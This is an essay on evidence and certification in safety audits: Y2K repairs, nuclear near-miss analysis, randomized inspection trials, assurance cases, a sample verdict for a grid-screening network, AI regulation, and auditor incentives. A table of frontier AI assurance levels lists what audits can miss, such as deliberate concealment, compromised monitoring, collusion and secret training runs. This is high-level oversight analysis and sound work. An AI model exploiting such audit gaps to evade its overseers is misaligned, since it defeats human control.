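People still disagree about whether work on the year-2000 problem (Y2K) prevented a disaster. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies checked and rewrote millions of lines of code. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, cites estimates that this work cost A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. In the first hour of the new year, the most serious computer failure reported in Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

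Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted, because places that had prepared little also fared well. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Eastern European countries did almost nothing, and many small American firms were not ready. None of them had significant problems. In his view, most organisations could have waited to repair all but a few critical systems until they failed.

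Quiggin also argues that the outcome was predictable. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. But the 1999 record only weakly supports that estimate. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, a year without failures is compatible with an average of up to three, which would imply five or six from 2000 onwards. Many organisations had also already made repairs by 1999.

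The US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, as Quiggin quotes it, defended the programme by saying that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public knew about almost none of them. Other defenders suggested that the less prepared countries depended less on computers or had benefited from American work. Quiggin answers that computers were everywhere in Italy, and that countries with older systems should have had more trouble. He also doubts that Italy could have used American repairs if every device needed its own check. This last argument is convincing for programs written for one organisation, but less so for packaged software, which a supplier can repair once for customers in every country.

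Twenty-five years later, Quiggin's *Y2K* found that hardly anyone had changed their mind. In the comments, a software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems recalled finding faults that would have affected pathology services for millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin replied that programmers with such critical systems were right to fix them. He objected to treating everything the same way, even checking whether microwave ovens were compliant. The two sides disagree less than the usual argument over whether Y2K was a hoax suggests.

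The international comparison supports Quiggin on minor systems. Italy did much less than Australia and had no visible disaster, so Australia's additional checking probably prevented few serious failures. The comparison does not show that repairs to critical systems were unnecessary, because Italy made those too. Nobody worked out how much of Australia's A$12 billion went on each kind of system, so the claim that "most of it was wasted" remains a judgement. Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen, and the officials who praised the programme had run it.

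Quiggin's explanation for the spending also applies to audits. Anyone who advised waiting for failures risked blame if one occurred, while those who advised full repairs could credit that work for a quiet new year, whether or not it had made any difference.

Programmers at the time could get better evidence by setting the clock forward on a test copy of the unrepaired program and seeing what it did. A published sample of such tests would have shown how many failures the repairs prevented and how serious they were. Similarly, an auditor whose findings lead to a grid-screening network being retrained can keep the old version and run it alongside the new one without using its output. If the full power-flow calculation shows that the old network would have missed 12 overloads in the following year and the new one missed two, the retraining prevented ten misses.

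### Near misses at nuclear plants

Prevention usually leaves some trace of danger on the record, often a near miss in which several things went wrong and one safeguard held. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how close each such event at a nuclear plant came to damaging the reactor core. Core damage is so rare that counting accidents would reveal very little.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how staff screen the event reports that plants must file and analyse the potentially serious ones with a risk model of the plant. If something upset the plant's operation, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that core damage would follow. If equipment was merely out of order for a time, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over that period. An event generally counts as a precursor if this figure is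 at least one in a million, as important at one in 10,000 and as significant at one in 1,000.

On 10 August 2020 a windstorm damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down, and two emergency diesel generators supplied power for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, but operators bypassed the strainer, the generator kept running, and the core was not damaged.

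NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds* (2021) shows how staff calculated a probability of core damage from this event. In their model, they treated the loss of outside power as certain, the strainer as clogged, and the recovery of outside power within 12 hours as failed. They still gave equipment that had worked a chance of failing, including both generators, which had run throughout. The most likely route to core damage was the failure of both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems, with no power restored within 30 minutes. The probabilities of all the routes added up to an average of 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 1,250.

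This figure depends on the model, as the replay of a braking car does. Uncertainty about the failure rates alone gives a range from one in 10,000 to one in 500. If the model leaves out the plant's portable backup equipment, the probability rises to 7.8 × 10⁻³, or about one in 130. If the generator with the bypassed strainer was twice as likely to stop running as the model assumed, the probability is 1.5 × 10⁻³, or about one in 670, which is enough to make the event "significant".

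The analysis was useful even without a precise answer. According to NRC's *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021), staff then studied how a similar storm would affect eight other plants. They found that spare generators that need no outside cooling water and a way to bypass a clogged strainer would each greatly reduce the risk.

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts ten precursors, or near misses, in 2024 and 74 over the decade. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of near misses is a poor measure of danger. The report also takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that the regulator's oversight is effective, but the trend could have been just as flat if the oversight had made no difference.

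Grid operators could apply the method to a learned component. Suppose a screening network labels the grid "secure" for two hours although losing line A would overload line B. Line A fails once in two years on average, so its chance of failing in those two hours is about one in 9,000. If one such overload in 20 leads to a blackout, the error created a blackout risk of about one in 175,000. Adding up such figures over a year would show whether the network's errors are becoming more dangerous, long before any blackout. As with any simulation, the total would cover only the hazards in the model.

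### Whether audits prevent failures

Audits are meant to prevent failures, but an audited component that runs for a year without a serious failure might have done so without the audit. Comparing audited components with unaudited ones is misleading if auditors choose those that have just had trouble, since many of those would have improved anyway. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of this kind can give highly inaccurate results for workplace safety inspections.

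California's safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared the change in injuries after inspection at 409 of these workplaces with the change at 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by about 9% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

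Levine (2012) told Congress that the analysis resembled that of a clinical trial. But the U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, classes it as nonexperimental and its evidence as "moderate", for two reasons. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they had to assemble the comparison group themselves, matching on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen workplaces to visit. The review notes, however, that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections. Another weakness is that the study counted compensation claims, so a firm that discouraged claims after an inspection would appear safer.

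A later study of a federal programme supports the result. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate and allocated some inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, again a 9% reduction. They estimate that the programme could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most.

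A trial of AI audits would need about 1,850 failures in the unaudited group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% reduction at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that failures are independent. If each component fails five times during the trial, that takes 370 components in each group. If the trial counts only serious failures, and each component has one per century, each group needs 185,000 component-years. Detecting a halving of the failure rate would take only about 47 failures in the unaudited group. A trial is therefore realistic for frequent failures such as blocked payments or missed overloads, but not for rare ones such as blackouts.

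The researchers would also have to count failures the same way for both groups. Audits often improve record-keeping, so audited components could appear to fail more often only because their operators log more failures. If several companies use the same vendor's model, an audit at one of them may lead the vendor to repair the model for all of them, which hides the audit's benefit. In that case, the trial should assign whole models, rather than individual customers, to be audited or not.

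It is unclear whether anyone has run such a trial. Experiments with planted faults test whether auditors can find them, but not whether finding faults reduces failures in service. A regulator that can audit only 50 of 200 components a year could start a trial at almost no extra cost by choosing the first 50 at random. The other 150 would be the comparison group until they were audited.

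## What auditors can responsibly certify

An auditor may finish with test results, an operating record, a proof covering part of the operating domain and a review of the training data. Each supports a different claim. The auditor has to combine them into one statement, and most people who rely on that statement will never read the evidence.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Engineers in safety-critical industries combine evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain first formally introduced such cases in 1965, for its nuclear industry. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter version. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a record of something observed, and the argument explains why the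 evidence establishes the claim. A large claim rests on smaller ones. Ideally the smaller claims together guarantee it, so any doubt about the conclusion must be a doubt about a particular step.

Suppose an auditor wants to claim that a grid-screening network rarely misses an overload, because it missed none in a long test. The argument needs at least four smaller claims:

- The test demands follow the operational profile.
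- The full power-flow calculation gives the right answers.
- The tested network is the one in the control room.
- The network passed a stated number of tests in succession, with no other failures.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the last claim is worded this way because almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody counts the failures. The auditor also has to justify a fifth claim, that nothing else could have made the test misleading.

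Evidence must also distinguish between a claim and its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe compares the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true with the probability of seeing it if *c* is false:

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)].

The score is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a good network fails once in a million demands and a bad one fails once in 10,000. The good one has a 97% chance of passing 30,000 independent tests and the bad one has a 5% chance, so a pass scores 0.90. Suppose also that the developers of 95% of good networks and 85% of bad ones can document that they followed their own procedures. Such a document scores only 0.06. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating such scores, but they think asking the question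 informally improves a case.

Engineers call anything that could undermine the argument a defeater. It may show that the evidence is too weak or irrelevant, or be evidence that the claim is false. The case records each defeater and how the engineers dealt with it. Some doubts always remain, and the case must show that somebody examined and deliberately accepted them.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single number can express confidence in an assurance case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the Assurance 2.0 method to part of an argument that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%, even if the components were independent.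 Reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion would require about 99.3% in each component. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for judgements about future events, although several independent arguments for the same claim might help.

### The search for confirming evidence

People who build an assurance case usually want to show that the system is safe, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is a natural concern and note that some critics consider the bias endemic. Feakins and colleagues use "paper safety" to describe cases that are bureaucratic exercises in confirming what the developer already believed. They also cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm how developers reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

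Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the method itself should force people to look for defeaters, which are reasons to reject the claim. Outside reviewers are a good defence against bias, but they usually arrive late and only occasionally, while the search for defeaters continues throughout development. A separate team can also write a countercase, which argues that the claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend that at least some of the challengers come from outside the company.

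This is a sensible reply, but the 2020 paper left the usefulness of countercases for later work to determine. An audit firm could test its own reviewers by planting flaws in an assurance case, such as test results from an older version of the network, and counting how many the reviewers find. Without such a test, a long list of resolved defeaters may only show that the team chose easy ones.

### A sample verdict

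The verdict below is for an invented operator that screens 177 lines every 15 minutes, or about 6.2 million demands a year.

| Part of the verdict | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The network outputs "secure" on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands when the outage would in fact load another line more than 10% above its rating. |
| Operating domain | Single-line outages, starting from the normal line layout, at loads from 40% of the forecast peak up to the peak. An input check sends all other demands to the full power-flow calculation. |
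| Version | Release 3.2, identified by its checksum, on the control room's present hardware and software. |
| Evidence | No misses in 50,000 demands drawn at random from a year of records that the developers had not used in training. No misses in 5,000 further demands from hours of heavy solar export. The auditor had access to the training data and the parameters. |
| Confidence | 99% for the claim as it applies to the recorded year. Its extension to the coming year depends on the auditor's judgement that the mix of demands will stay similar. |
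| Untested conditions | Loss of two lines at once, runaway voltage, the first seconds after a disturbance, failed or forged meter readings, and operators' reactions to false alarms. |
| Expiry | 12 months after the date of the test. |
| Withdrawal | Any retraining, any change to the hardware or line layout, a doubling of the share of heavy solar hours, an error in the reference calculation, or eight misses among 20,000 demands rechecked at random. |

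With no misses in 50,000 randomly selected demands, the upper bound on the miss rate at 99% confidence is 4.6/50,000, or just under one in 10,000. Neighbouring demands are so similar that misses can come in runs, but random selection still makes the sample representative of the whole year.

The operating domain needs the input check. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, assume the worst about any demand outside the tested conditions, namely that the component fails. If *b* is the bound from testing and *u* is the share of demands outside the domain, the overall failure probability is at most

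*b*(1 − *u*) + *u*.

If one demand in 1,000 fell outside the domain undetected, the bound for the grid network would rise from one in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. More testing inside the domain could not bring it below 10 in 10,000. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a component that must recognise stop signs on German roads, with a permitted failure probability of 0.002. If 0.05% of its use is outside the stated conditions, such as after crossing into France, testing has to show a failure probability of no more than about 0.0015 within them.

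The claim permits up to 620 misses a year, so the operator has to decide whether that is acceptable. A miss matters only if the line fails before the next screening. If each line fails once in two years on average, the chance that a given line fails in any 15 minutes is about one in 70,000. With 620 misses a year, the operator should expect an unforeseen overload about once in 110 years. But this assumes that misses and line failures are unrelated. If all the misses happened in storms, when lines fail 100 times as often, there would be nearly one unforeseen overload a year. An auditor who reports the network's failure rate should therefore also check when its errors are most likely.

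"No faults found" would be true of this network, but also of one the auditor had tested for only ten minutes. It leaves out what the auditor looked for and how likely the search was to find it. "Safe" would claim too much, because it would cover all the untested conditions, including the loss of two lines at once. If the evidence doesn't support any useful claim, the auditor should say so and decline to certify the component.

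An auditor of a credit model could responsibly certify the default rate among approved borrowers over a stated period. To certify how many applicants the bank had wrongly turned away, the auditor would need the bank to have approved a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse.

When an operator buys a component, the vendor may hold much of the evidence. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular assurance cases, in which a manufacturer builds its own case on those of its suppliers. A grid operator would still have to show that its control room meets the conditions in the vendor's case.

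Some parts of a verdict also become outdated faster than others. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect findings about a model's behaviour to become outdated fastest and findings about governance slowest. For example, retraining the grid network would invalidate the test result, but not necessarily the auditor's findings about who can authorise a new release.

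### What the rules demand

Existing rules rarely require a verdict this specific. Most require evidence that a company followed a sound process, and those that also require evidence about outcomes usually let the company decide what counts as passing.

The EU AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating. The high-risk category also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. The duties for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement. For both infrastructure and credit systems, the provider assesses its own compliance without needing an outside body. Most of the duties concern process, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider must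 also produce evidence about outcomes by testing the system against thresholds set in advance and declaring its accuracy. But the Act sets no acceptable failure rate, so two providers could both comply with very different failure rates.

American bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on model risk, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It describes "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get a model changed. It also describes outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what happened. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds.

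The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers conventional machine learning, such as a typical fraud or credit model, but not AI agents or generative AI, such as a language model that answers customers. Under the guidance, the bank should still have suitable controls for that language model. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including the kinds the guidance leaves out. The Basel backtest is much stricter about outcomes, because it sets the number of exceptions at which a bank needs more capital.

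Two standards for vehicles are built around the assurance case. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists what a safety case must address and calls for companies to track safety indicators after release. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, covers the AI's safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring. Both call for evidence about process and outcomes, but neither sets a crash or failure rate that every vehicle must meet. Companies can adopt them voluntarily, but a regulator or customer may require them.

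New York's order to its utilities requires an inventory of their AI, but an inventory is neither kind of evidence. The two-part approach in British nuclear practice calls for both kinds, and a licensing case can include a numerical claim, as the Sizewell B case did.

There is a good argument for examining how a system was developed. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because the test aircraft did not crash. But developers of learned components lack the decades of experience that taught aircraft engineers which practices work, so an auditor should give less weight to a well-documented process and more to tests of the finished component.

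### Assurance levels for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks, with queries to the model and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
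| 2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of the computing hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

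At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might also reproduce the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

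Some of this applies well to power grids and banks. Each level comes with a list of what the audit cannot detect, and Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The sample verdict includes both features. Level 2 also includes a check that the audited model is the one in use, which an operator needs whenever a vendor can update a component remotely.

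The levels are less useful for a single component, because they describe how far an auditor could be deceived, not how often the component fails. A level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a screening network misses one overload in 50, while an auditor with only ordinary query access could support a bound of one in 10,000 for another network, because the full power-flow calculation provides the right answers to check against. Much of the work at the higher levels also goes into finding secret training runs, which are not the main concern at an electric utility.

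The levels also combine access with independence, but auditors in a bank often have one without the other. An internal validator may have the full access of level 3 but works for the company whose model it checks. Brundage and colleagues want somebody other than the audited company to pay for a level 3 audit. A certificate for a bank or grid component should therefore list separately the auditor's access, the auditor's independence and the component's measured failure rate.

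### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the audited company for work has a reason to report what the company wants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator.

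The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify it for false reports. Even so, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

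The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
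- In the second year they linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The changes cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from choosing more honest auditors.

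The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the factories with the highest readings. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for the worst violations, and the factories expected it to receive more accurate reports.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. A large audit firm in New York may have more to lose from a scandal than a small one in Gujarat, but it may also earn far more from its client.

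The experiment still gives good reason not to rely on qualifications and rotation alone when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator could collect a fee from every utility or bank, assign auditors from an approved list and pay them at a fixed rate. It could also have a second team repeat a random fifth of the audits. An auditor who falsified ten reports would then have an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked.

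A second team that rechecks an AI component should draw its own test cases from the operational profile. In Gujarat, the engineers could expose an invented reading by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. But an AI auditor can also mislead by choosing easy test cases or a narrow operating domain, and rerunning the same tests would not reveal that. Testing a grid-screening network on new cases would take a few hours of computing. For a credit model, the bank would have to keep the applications and later repayment records, and the team would have to wait until the loans had run their term.

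Honest audit reports may also have less effect where nobody acts on them. Gujarat's factories faced fines, closure or the loss of their electricity supply. A bank faces no criticism merely for departing from the new American guidance on models, so an unfavourable audit may have little effect unless the bank's own board acts on it.
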